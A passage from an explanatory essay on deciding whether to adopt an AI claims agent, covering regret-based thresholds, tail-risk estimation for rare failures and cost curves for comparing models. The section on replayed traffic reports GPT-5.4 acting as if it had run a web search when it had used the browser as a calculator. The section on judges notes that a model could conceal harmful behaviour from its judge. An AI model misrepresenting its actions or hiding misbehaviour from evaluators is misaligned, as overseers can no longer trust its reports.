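A 95% bound corresponds to t = 1.645. The largest regret from wrongly adopting an agent is then 0.0082 standard errors, which occurs when the agent is slightly worse than the baseline. The largest regret from wrongly refusing one is 0.84 standard errors, which occurs when the agent is about one and a half standard errors better. The ratio of the second regret to the first, K, is about 102. For a 99% bound, K is about 970.

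An insurer that requires a 95% bound is therefore acting as if one unit lost by wrongly adopting the system were as bad as 102 units forgone by wrongly refusing it. This weighting comes on top of c, which already makes a failure count 100 times as much as a good output. A compliance officer who raises c to be safe and then also requires 95% confidence has allowed for the same concern twice, perhaps without noticing.

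The insurer could instead choose K and derive the confidence level from it. A K of 2, close to the weight people in experiments often give to losses relative to gains, corresponds to about 60% confidence, and a K of 10 to about 80%. With eight failures in 1,000 claims and a c of 100, the insurer should adopt the system only if its K is below about 6.

There are good reasons to set K above 1. An adopted agent may be hard to remove once the claims staff have left, whereas a refused one can be tested again next month. A strict threshold also discourages vendors from submitting weak agents in the hope of a lucky result. But these reasons make a K of 102 hard to defend unless adoption is close to irreversible.

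Variation in regret is another argument for caution. Tetenov's criterion averages regret over repeated tests, so a rule that usually does well but occasionally does very badly can score the same as one that is steadily mediocre. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) penalises large regrets more than proportionally. Opocher reports that if the penalty is the square of the regret, the best rule adopts the system for a share of cases, and that share rises smoothly with the estimated gain. For the insurer's estimate, which is about two-thirds of a standard error above zero, the share would be about 84%. Opocher doubts that policymakers would use such rules, but an insurer can quite easily send a random share of its claims to an agent.

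### Guarantees for someone who relies on another's analysis

The person deciding whether to adopt a system often can't check the statistics. In *Certified Decisions*, Andrews and Chen (2025) consider a decision-maker who receives a recommendation from an analyst and an upper bound on its loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α. They call this bound a P-certificate. The decision-maker also has a safe default with a known loss C, and all losses lie between 0 and 1.

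If the decision-maker adopts only when the certified limit is no higher than C, the expected loss is at most C + α(1 − C). The certificate fails with probability at most α, and the extra loss over the default is then at most 1 − C. Otherwise, adopting does no worse than the default. The bound applies however little the decision-maker knows about the process behind the data. Andrews and Chen show that, under further assumptions about the decision-maker's caution and beliefs, this rule is also the best one that doesn't randomise.

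The guarantee is weak when failures cause large losses. In the insurer's units, the permitted extra loss is α × c, or 5 units per claim at 95% confidence with c = 100. This is large because the theorem allows for an agent that fails on every claim and is adopted because of a faulty certificate. If the insurer knows that its test was a fair sample of independent claims, it can calculate the worst expected loss directly, which is only about 0.002 units per claim. The theorem is most useful to someone who trusts the certificate but knows nothing else about the test.

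Andrews and Chen suggest a way to check that trust. When losses are monetary, an analyst who believes in a 95% certificate should be willing to sell, for 5 cents and before anyone sees the data, a policy that pays $1 if the certificate turns out to be wrong. An insurer could ask a vendor to sell such a policy. For losses with no upper limit, they propose a different certificate, based on the expected ratio of the actual loss to the stated limit. A decision-maker who follows it can at most double the expected loss of the default.

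*Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for choosing among many options whose values are estimated with unequal precision. The rule calculates a lower confidence bound for each option and picks the option with the highest bound. Each bound is the option's estimated value minus a multiple of its standard error, and the multiple is large enough for all the bounds to hold together with, for example, 95% confidence. The chosen option's true value therefore exceeds its bound with that confidence, without any further correction for having selected the option with the highest bound.

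Suppose the insurer compares two agents with c = 100. Agent A failed on 12 of 2,000 claims and agent B on 72 of 10,000. A has the higher estimated gain, 0.39 units per claim against 0.27. With two independent tests the factor is about 1.96, so the lower bounds are 0.05 for A and 0.11 for B, and the insurer picks B under the rule. If the insurer treats the baseline as another option worth exactly zero, it adopts an agent only when the highest lower bound is positive.

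Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the rule to social programmes in the United States. Among programmes for adults over 25, picking the one with the highest estimated return would put the whole budget into a single employment service. Their rule also funded Medicaid and job training, which had some of the highest estimated returns and much more precise estimates. They state that the method deals with statistical uncertainty, and they leave deep uncertainty for later work.

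### Whether pessimism is optimal

Researchers have studied a form of the same question in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to act from a fixed set of past records, without trying anything new. Estimates of an action's value are noisy when the action appears rarely in the records, and the action with the highest estimate is often one of these rare ones. Pessimistic methods therefore choose the action with the highest lower bound on its value.

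In 2021, Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang showed that a pessimistic method comes close to the best possible worst-case performance in a standard class of problems. How far it falls short depends on how well the records cover the best course of action, so poor data about irrelevant actions does little harm. In the same year, Chenjun Xiao and colleagues studied one-off choices among a fixed set of actions and found that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules were all minimax optimal. They could justify pessimism only with a different criterion, which accounts for how hard it is to predict the best achievable value in each problem.

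The theorem of Chernozhukov and colleagues fits this pattern. As data accumulate, regret shrinks at the same rate whether one chooses the option with the highest estimate or the one with the highest lower bound. The lower bound gives a smaller constant, which depends on how precisely the best options are estimated rather than the noisiest ones. Choosing by the lower bound therefore helps most when some options have much more evidence than others. An insurer with thousands of results for one agent and a few dozen for another has good reason to use it. These results give no special support to the 95% level when a single agent is compared with a well-known baseline.

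### The objection to conventional levels

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, argues that the 5% and 95% conventions have no foundation as decision rules. They allow a much higher chance of missing a benefit than of raising a false alarm, and they do not account for how much is at stake in either case. He notes that in common kinds of trial, choosing the treatment with the better average outcome comes close to minimising the largest regret.

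*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives an example in which the conventional error rates lead to a large expected loss. Wrongly replacing a standard treatment would shorten patients' lives by two-thirds of a year on average, and wrongly keeping it would shorten them by four years. A conventional test has a 5% chance of the first mistake and a 20% chance of the second, so its largest expected loss is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 years. Swapping the two error rates reduces the largest expected loss to 0.2 years.

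Manski's real example is an early trial of the drugs lopinavir and ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Nineteen of the 99 patients who received the drugs died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who did not. The researchers reported no benefit because the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Manski objects that the result was suggestive evidence in favour of the drugs, and that there was no reason to defer to standard care for a new disease. The much larger RECOVERY trial in Britain later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, so caution was right in this case. One outcome can't settle which rule is better, but it shows that a favourable average from 199 people is weak evidence.

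His point about deference applies to the insurer. Demanding strong evidence before replacing a careful, well-staffed team does little harm, but if claimants wait months for an answer, turning down a good agent does real harm. The value per claim already counts the wait as part of the gain, but a K of 102 then discounts that gain almost to nothing.

Decision rules based on the mean or the bound assume that the insurer must decide now. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, add the option of collecting more data at a known cost. Under minimax regret, the best rule is to adopt after a clearly positive estimate, refuse after a clearly negative one and keep testing in between. The middle range is wide when testing is cheap. When testing is prohibitively expensive, the range disappears and the rule becomes to adopt on any positive mean. They recommend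 reporting the A-value, the highest cost at which more testing would still be worthwhile.

They applied this to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout of each. The median A-value was about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000 because a few programmes had estimates that were inconclusive and imprecise. If a follow-up study cost $500,000, it would be justified for just three programmes.

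The insurer's result is a good reason to consider more testing. Over 100,000 claims at a c of 100, an agent with a 0.5% failure rate gains 49,500 units, while one with a 1.2% rate loses 21,200. If checking a test claim takes about as much staff time as settling one, another 1,000 test claims cost roughly 1,000 units. This calculation ignores the benefits lost while waiting. Epanomeritakis and Viviano also ignore them, which they consider reasonable when the delay is short compared with the time the policy will run.

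### Errors that the bound does not cover

A confidence bound accounts only for random variation in which cases are sampled for the test. If hurried wording lowers the agent's success rate by one percentage point, as in the earlier example, the failure rate in use is 1.8%, above the 95% bound of 1.44%. Testing a million neatly typed claims would give a much tighter bound but would not reveal the effect of hurried wording.

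Opocher describes a result by the economist Jörg Stoye for cases where the gain in use may differ from the gain in the test by up to a known amount. As long as that amount is below about 1.25 standard errors, adopting the system if the estimated gain is positive still minimises the largest regret. Beyond that, the best rule gives the test less weight, and eventually none. As a test grows and its standard error shrinks, the possible difference between test and use becomes the main source of uncertainty, and further testing under the same conditions does not reduce it.

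Grading errors also affect the bound. If the graders notice only four out of five serious failures, the eight they found represent about ten, so the upper bound rises from 1.44% to 1.8% and the break-even cost falls from 69 to 55. Graders who share the agent's misunderstanding of a policy clause could miss a larger share, and the test report would look just as precise.

The bound limits how often failures happen, not how much each one costs. An agent can meet the bound on p comfortably and still lose money if the test missed a costly kind of failure, such as the disclosure of a medical file.

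## Estimating rare and severe failures

To judge the costly failures that a test may miss, the insurer needs to measure how bad the worst outcomes are and estimate how often they happen.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two common measures of tail risk come from finance. Value at risk (VaR) is a threshold that losses exceed in at most a stated share of cases. If the VaR for the worst 1% is 10 units, no more than one claim in a hundred loses more than 10. CVaR, the average loss within the worst share, also reflects how far losses go beyond that threshold. For a share s, it is the average of the VaR over every share from 0 to s:

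CVaR(s) = (1/s) × ∫₀ˢ VaR(u) du

Suppose system A fails on 3% of tasks and loses 10 units each time, while system B fails on 0.1% and loses 200, and neither loses anything on a good output. Over 100,000 tasks, A loses 30,000 units and B loses 20,000. The worst 5% is 5,000 tasks, which include all the failures of both systems, so the average loss over those tasks (the CVaR) is 6 for A and 4 for B. The worst 1% is 1,000 tasks. All of A's are failures, so its CVaR is 10. B's include 100 failures that lose 20,000 units in total, so its CVaR is 20.

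| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per task | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| VaR, worst 1% | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 6 | 4 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | 20 |

B has the better mean and the better CVaR over the worst 5%, but A has the better CVaR over the worst 1%. The ranking switches at 2%. A vendor of either system could pick a share that favours its product, so the insurer should set the share before comparing the systems.

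Value at risk (VaR) is a poor guide here. At the 1% level it favours B, because B fails less than 1% of the time and so has a VaR of zero. B's VaR would still be zero if each failure cost 200,000 units.

The ranking also depends on whether the insurer looks at single claims or whole years. With 100,000 independent claims a year, the average total loss in the worst 1% of years is about 31,400 units for A and 25,500 for B, so B is better even in the tail. An insurer that pays for the failures itself should look at annual totals. The per-claim figure matters more when each loss falls on one claimant, who can't average it over other people's claims.

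### What a test without failures shows

System B, like an agent that discloses a file once in 1,000 claims, has a 37% chance of passing all of 1,000 independent tests. The insurer would then estimate its mean loss and every CVaR at zero. System B also has a 37% chance of failing exactly once, which gives the correct CVaR of 20 over the worst 1%, and a 26% chance of failing at least twice, which gives an estimate of 40 or more.

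A clean test does still limit the failure rate. If each test fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand tests without a failure give a bound of 0.3%.

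Suppose the insurer's 1,000 test claims included no disclosures of medical files, and that each disclosure would cause a loss of 1,000 units. If the disclosure rate were at the upper bound of 3 in 1,000, the average loss would be 3 units per claim, three times the gain from a good output. To bring the bound on this loss below 0.1 units, the insurer has to show that the rate is under one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 test claims without a disclosure.

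To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one in a million claims, a tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4.6 million. A system that fails on exactly one in a million claims has a 5% chance of passing all 3 million tests. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 58 million.

### The limits of testing

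Software engineers reached the limits of testing decades ago with aircraft controls. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would expect to wait 114 years.

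Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its testers removed bugs. According to the trend, the testers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

A claims agent is easier to test, because its target applies to each claim rather than each hour and it can process many test claims at once. But someone still has to decide whether each result is correct. At five minutes per claim, checking 3 million claims would take one person about 125 working years.

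Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that faster computers now let engineers simulate very long tests, so the main doubts concern the software that runs the test and the method for judging the results. They reject a single numerical limit for all systems, because what a test can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. When the evidence falls short of the requirement, they recommend accepting limited confidence, openly relaxing the requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk, or not deploying the system.

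### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually has other evidence besides a test, such as how carefully developers built the system or how it performed elsewhere. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results by expressing it as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. In choosing a prior, however, the assessor may assume what the test was supposed to show.

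Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger because it requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. Many priors fit such a belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

The amount of failure-free testing required can depend heavily on the choice of prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) start with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. Under this prior, software has to handle 4,602 requests without a failure before an assessor can be 99% confident that it will handle the next 46 without one. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and use the least favourable prior that matches them. The requirement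 rises to between 39,294 and 46,861 requests, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

One defensible belief can make a short test much more informative for the insurer. Suppose it can justify 90% confidence that the disclosure rate is below one in 100,000, but can justify no other belief about the rate. After 1,000 claims without a disclosure, the least favourable prior consistent with that belief gives an expected rate of about one in 20,000. If a disclosure costs 1,000 units, that is 0.05 units per claim, compared with the 3 units allowed for under the rule of three. Most of the improvement depends on the 90% figure, so the insurer would need good evidence for it.

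A single disclosure during the test would invalidate this argument. The insurer's stated belief is compatible with a 90% chance that the agent never discloses files, and it sets no limit on the disclosure rate if the agent does. A disclosure rules out the first possibility, so the least favourable conclusion is that the agent discloses a file on nearly every claim, even if it went on to handle a million claims correctly. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the failure rate is very unlikely to be high. Salako and Muhammad show that even then, with some starting beliefs, no amount of testing without failures can make up for one failure.

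Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after a developer fixes a fault, it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the count. With the prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, one failure then raises the requirement from 4,602 requests to 9,229.

These figures all assume independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic reliability claims. Copies of one AI model share weaknesses, so the warning applies to the claims agent.

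### Sampling where failures are more common

Importance sampling makes it possible to estimate a rare failure without waiting for it. Researchers draw outputs from a second model that fails more often, then weight each output to correct for the difference. For one query, the estimate from k outputs x₁ to xₖ is:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if a judge rates the output harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model produces that output, and q is the probability that the second model does.

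Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the second model does so half the time. In the simplest case, each harmful answer from the second model gets a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the second model are harmful, so the estimate is 250/5,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

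Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to five small language models with public weights. They used 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took one output per request, choosing the most likely word at each step. When they drew 10,000 random outputs per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. Across the five models, this second figure ranged from 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B.

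These percentages are shares of requests, and a request counts if even one of its 10,000 outputs was harmful. One output per request is therefore a poor guide to how a service behaves when it receives the same request thousands of times. Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the reduction was largest for the rarest behaviour.

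The estimate is correct on average, but a single run can be badly wrong if the second model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does. If half the original model's harmful outputs are of a kind that the second model produces once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples will usually include none of them, and the estimate will be half the true rate. Angell and colleagues also needed the models' weights, which an insurer buying an agent from a vendor usually can't get.

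An insurer can instead concentrate on difficult inputs, which requires only the ability to run the agent. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily around particular values. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues used early failures to learn which values were likely to cause more, sampled those values more often, and weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. This took up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling and showed that the failure rates of two models with accuracy above 99.9% differed by a factor of 2.4.

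The claims agent may have similar weak points, such as a particular currency or policy clause. But the search needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few. The method therefore has no starting point for a kind of failure that has never occurred in testing.

A search for rare failures can start before any have been found if severity comes in degrees. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) draw random prompts, keep those with the most severe outputs, generate variations on them and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth and 30% of the last sample crosses the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. They estimated the probability of extremely long outputs with as few as 200 runs. The method suits output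 length because the search can progress from fairly long outputs to extremely long ones. It may work less well for errors such as sending a medical file to the wrong person, which can happen without a milder version of the error coming first.

### Forecasting the worst query

Even a precise estimate for each test query leaves out the queries that nobody tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast the most dangerous query in a much larger deployment. They first estimate, for each test query, the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then convert this into a score:

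ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, predicts how the highest scores grow. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If the line has intercept b and slope −a, the score that one query in n exceeds is:

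ψ(n) = (b + ln n)/a

For example, suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Along the line, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

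Small errors grow quickly under this extrapolation. If the estimate for the riskiest query in a thousand had been 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.27%, about a sixth of the original forecast.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of it. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

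Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. Forecasts were also accurate in a smaller experiment that used full answers. Angell and colleagues propose their estimates as a replacement for the single-sentence measure.

A forecast of the worst query can still understate the risk of the whole deployment, because small probabilities add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

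### When a few failures account for most of the cost

Angell and Jones used importance sampling and extreme-value forecasts to estimate how often an output crosses a threshold, not how much harm the resulting failure does. Pan and colleagues argue that the severity of AI agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic.

Suppose the cost of a failure follows a Pareto distribution, which economists use for wealth. Every failure costs at least 10 units, and the probability that it costs more than x is (10/x) to the power of 1.1. The average cost is then 110 units. Only 0.6% of failures cost more than 1,000 units, but they account for 63% of the average.

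A test with eight failures has a 95% chance of including none of these expensive failures. In tests that include none, the average cost of a failure is about 41 units, so at a failure rate of 0.8% the insurer would expect a gain of 0.67 units per claim, when the true gain is 0.11. If the exponent were 1 or less, the average cost would be infinite, and so would the CVaR at every level. Real losses have some limit, but the estimate would then depend almost entirely on that limit, which the insurer can't learn from test failures. A cap on payments sets a known limit on losses from overpayments, but not on losses from disclosures.

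### Mistakes by the judge

Researchers can't read millions of outputs, so another language model usually judges them. Its errors matter more as failures become rarer. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 and real failures occur once in a million, a million outputs will produce about 100 false alarms and one real failure.

If a completely safe model were sampled 10,000 times per request, the same false alarm rate would produce at least one apparent failure on 63% of requests. But false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, because the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. They would explain it only if the judge made many more mistakes on Llama's outputs than on Olmo's.

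People can remove false alarms by reading the flagged outputs, which are few. Missed failures are harder to find because they remain among the unflagged outputs. They make every estimate too low, as they do with human graders. A model that deliberately conceals harmful behaviour could make the judge miss even more.

### Queries from a different source

A tail estimate applies only to the kind of queries that researchers sampled. Angell and colleagues reworded 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the models' safety training. For one request, a rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. They could predict the worst risks among unseen rewordings, but those rewordings came from the same set as the measured ones. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from one source, and they note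 that real attackers may adapt to the model.

Replaying real traffic is a partial solution. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. After release, they compared forecasts based on these counts with what happened. Forecasts from recent traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from public conversations collected in 2023 and 2024.

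GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software environments, not from changes in what users asked. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

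The insurer could replay last month's claims in the same way, with a simulated payment system so that the test doesn't send real money. Its forecast for common failures might then be within a factor of two or three, but it still couldn't forecast very rare ones. A replay of one million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as importance sampling does. This would not reveal failures that depend on a new tool, because conversations with the old model may contain nothing that leads the new model to use it.

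## Finding the failure cost at which adoption stops paying

The insurer can settle much of the decision before anyone estimates c. Its test gives a break-even cost of 124 times the $20 saved by a well-settled claim, so the agent breaks even when a serious failure costs $2,480 on average. The managers only have to judge whether the real cost is higher or lower. Someone who can't say whether a failure costs $400 or $900 can still tell that both are well below $2,480.

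The break-even cost is also uncertain, because it depends on the failure rate p. It falls to 69 at the 95% upper bound on p and rises to about 250 at the matching lower bound of about 0.4%. If everyone agrees that c is below 69, adopting pays throughout this range of p, and if everyone agrees that c is above 250, adopting loses money throughout it. More testing is most useful when c may lie between 69 and 250.

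### Plotting value against cost

With several options, the insurer can plot each one's value against c and discard any that is never the best. Suppose system A is right on 90% of tasks and wrong on 10%. System B is right on 75%, wrong on 2%, and abstains on the other 23%, which go to the baseline and count as zero.

value of A = 0.90 − 0.10c

value of B = 0.75 − 0.02c

| Failure cost | System A | System B | Best option |
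|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | A |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | A |
| 1.875 | 0.71 | 0.71 | A or B |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.65 | B |
| 9 | 0 | 0.57 | B |
| 37.5 | −2.85 | 0 | B or baseline |
| 50 | −4.10 | −0.25 | Baseline |

A is 15 percentage points more accurate than B, but it is the better choice only while a wrong answer loses less than 1.875 times what a right answer gains. Using A produces an expected net loss once a wrong answer loses more than 9 times that gain. For B, the threshold is 37.5 times.

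System C is right on 80% of tasks, wrong on 8% and abstains on 12%. The buyer can drop it without knowing c, because A is better than C whenever c is below 5 and B is better than C whenever c is above 0.83. Although neither A nor B is better than C across the whole range, the two ranges overlap and together cover every possible value of c.

Abstaining may also have a downside, such as a delay while staff pick up the task. If each handover loses half a unit of value, B's value falls by 0.115 and stays below A's until c reaches about 3.3.

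Casati, Noël and Yang (2021), in *On the Value of ML Models*, use the same formula and point out that ranking systems by accuracy amounts to setting the cost of errors at zero. They note that a system with 99% accuracy can be worth less than one with 1%. If the first gets the other 1% of tasks wrong and the second abstains on the other 99%, the second is worth more once c exceeds 98.

Accuracy is a sound way to rank systems that answer every task and whose failures cost the same on average, because the system with the lowest failure rate p then has the highest value however much a failure costs. The ranking can reverse only if some systems abstain or make mistakes that cost more on average.

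With real systems, too, the more accurate program can be the worse choice even at a modest failure cost. *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, by Sayin, Yang and colleagues, compares programs that classify product reviews as positive or negative and abstain when their confidence is too low for the given failure cost. On book reviews, the most accurate program scored 74% and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 70%. When an error cost four times the gain from a correct answer, the more accurate program lost 0.16 units per review and logistic regression gained 0.10, mainly because the more accurate program was overconfident and answered when it should have abstained. Correcting the confidence scores removed most of the losses, but which program was best still depended on the failure cost.

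Plotting each option's value against c can settle a disagreement without agreement on c itself. Suppose the vendor offers a cautious version of the claims agent that refers 10% of claims to staff and fails on 0.2%. Its value is 0.898 − 0.002c, which exceeds the original agent's when c is above about 16. At the head of operations' estimate of c = 40, the cautious version is worth 0.82 units per claim and the original 0.67. At the compliance officer's estimate of c = 400, the cautious version is worth 0.10 and the original loses 2.2. Both should prefer the cautious version, although the compliance officer has reason to ask for a larger test. Two failures in 1,000 claims are compatible with a true failure rate of 0.63%, at which the cautious version would break even at c = 142, well below the officer's estimate.

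### Treatment thresholds and decision curves

Doctors face a similar problem when they must treat or not treat a patient who may be ill. In 1980, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed treating when the probability of disease is above this threshold:

t = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here harm is the loss from treating a healthy person, and benefit is the gain from treating an ill one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. For an AI output, the harm is c and the benefit is 1, so the threshold is c/(1 + c). At a c of 100, an output should have at least a 99.0% chance of being good, and the claims agent's average is just above that, at 99.2%. Of every hundred tasks, B answers 77 and gets 75 of them right. That is 97.4% of its answers, which equals the threshold at its break-even cost of 37.5.

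Decision curves, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, apply this threshold to a whole group of patients. They plot a quantity called net benefit for each value of t:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of ill patients treated, FP the number of healthy patients treated, and n the total number of patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and at a threshold of 10% a model recommends treating 180, of whom 80 are ill. The net benefit is 0.080 − 0.100/9, or about 0.069, which is as good as treating 69 ill patients and no healthy ones. Treating everyone and treating no one both have a net benefit of zero at this threshold, so the model is useful here.

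For AI outputs, TP is the number of good outputs adopted, FP is the number of failures adopted, and t/(1 − t) is c, so net benefit equals the value per task. On a decision curve, the "treat none" line is the baseline, and "treat all" means adopting every output.

A medical model's decisions change along the curve, because a higher threshold means treating fewer people. Using a threshold to choose whom to treat works well only if the predicted risks are accurate. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) recommends adding a second curve that shows the net benefit the same model could reach if its predictions were perfectly calibrated. In the paper's simulation of 10,000 patients, better calibration alone would have improved the decisions substantially at thresholds between 10% and 60%.

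### The convex hull and cost curves

Computer scientists approached the same problem through the ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases a classifier catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett showed that a classifier can be optimal only if it lies on the convex hull, the tightest outward-curving boundary around all the points. Where on the hull the best classifier lies depends on this slope:

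slope = (cost of a false alarm × share of negatives) / (cost of a miss × share of positives)

The buyer choosing between A, B and C can draw a similar chart, with the percentage of wrong answers on the horizontal axis and the percentage of right answers on the vertical. The baseline is at (0, 0), B at (2, 75), C at (8, 80) and A at (10, 90). The slope from the baseline to B is 75/2 = 37.5, and the slope from B to A is 15/8 = 1.875. These slopes are the failure costs at which the best option changes. C is never worth choosing because it falls below the line from B to A. Sending a random 75% of tasks to A and the rest to B gives the same 8% wrong answers as C, but 86% right answers instead of 80%.

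Cost curves, developed by Chris Drummond and Robert Holte, show the same information as straight lines. For a fixed classification threshold, the expected loss is:

loss = C₊ × π₊ × (1 − TPR) + C₋ × π₋ × FPR

C₊ is the cost of missing a positive case, and C₋ is the cost of a false alarm. π₊ and π₋ are the shares of positive and negative cases, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates on the ROC chart. At each point along the horizontal axis, the classifier with the lowest line is best. In the version Millard and colleagues study, that axis is C₋/(C₋ + C₊), which runs from 0 to 1, so one chart covers every possible ratio of costs.

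Millard and colleagues compared decision curves with Brier curves, which are cost curves that set the classification threshold directly from the costs. They proved that both methods lead to the same choice of model at any single threshold. Averaging over several thresholds can lead to different choices, because decision curves hold the value of a correct positive fixed, while Brier curves hold the sum of the two error costs fixed.

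Whether A or B has the higher average value depends on the scale. Averaged over costs from 0 to 4, A has a value of 0.70 and B 0.71. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scale on which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The same costs correspond to thresholds t from 0 to 0.8, over which A averages 0.50 and B 0.44. The order changes because the second average gives more weight to low costs. Casati and colleagues suggest summarising the value curve by the area under it, but that area also depends on the scale. It is safer to keep the whole curve and examine it over the plausible values of c.

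### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Most well-known tests of language models still assign zero cost to a wrong answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four popular benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and finds that none gives credit for abstaining, so a wrong guess scores no worse than no answer.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, instead deducted a point for each wrong answer. They asked 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them that abstaining was better than being wrong. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36%, had the best score because it guessed less. Their published rates are enough to recalculate the scores at other penalties, apart from small rounding errors:

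| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at penalty 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 39 | 14 | −10 | −60 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 39 | 19 | 0 | −39 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 36 | 20 | 5 | −26 |
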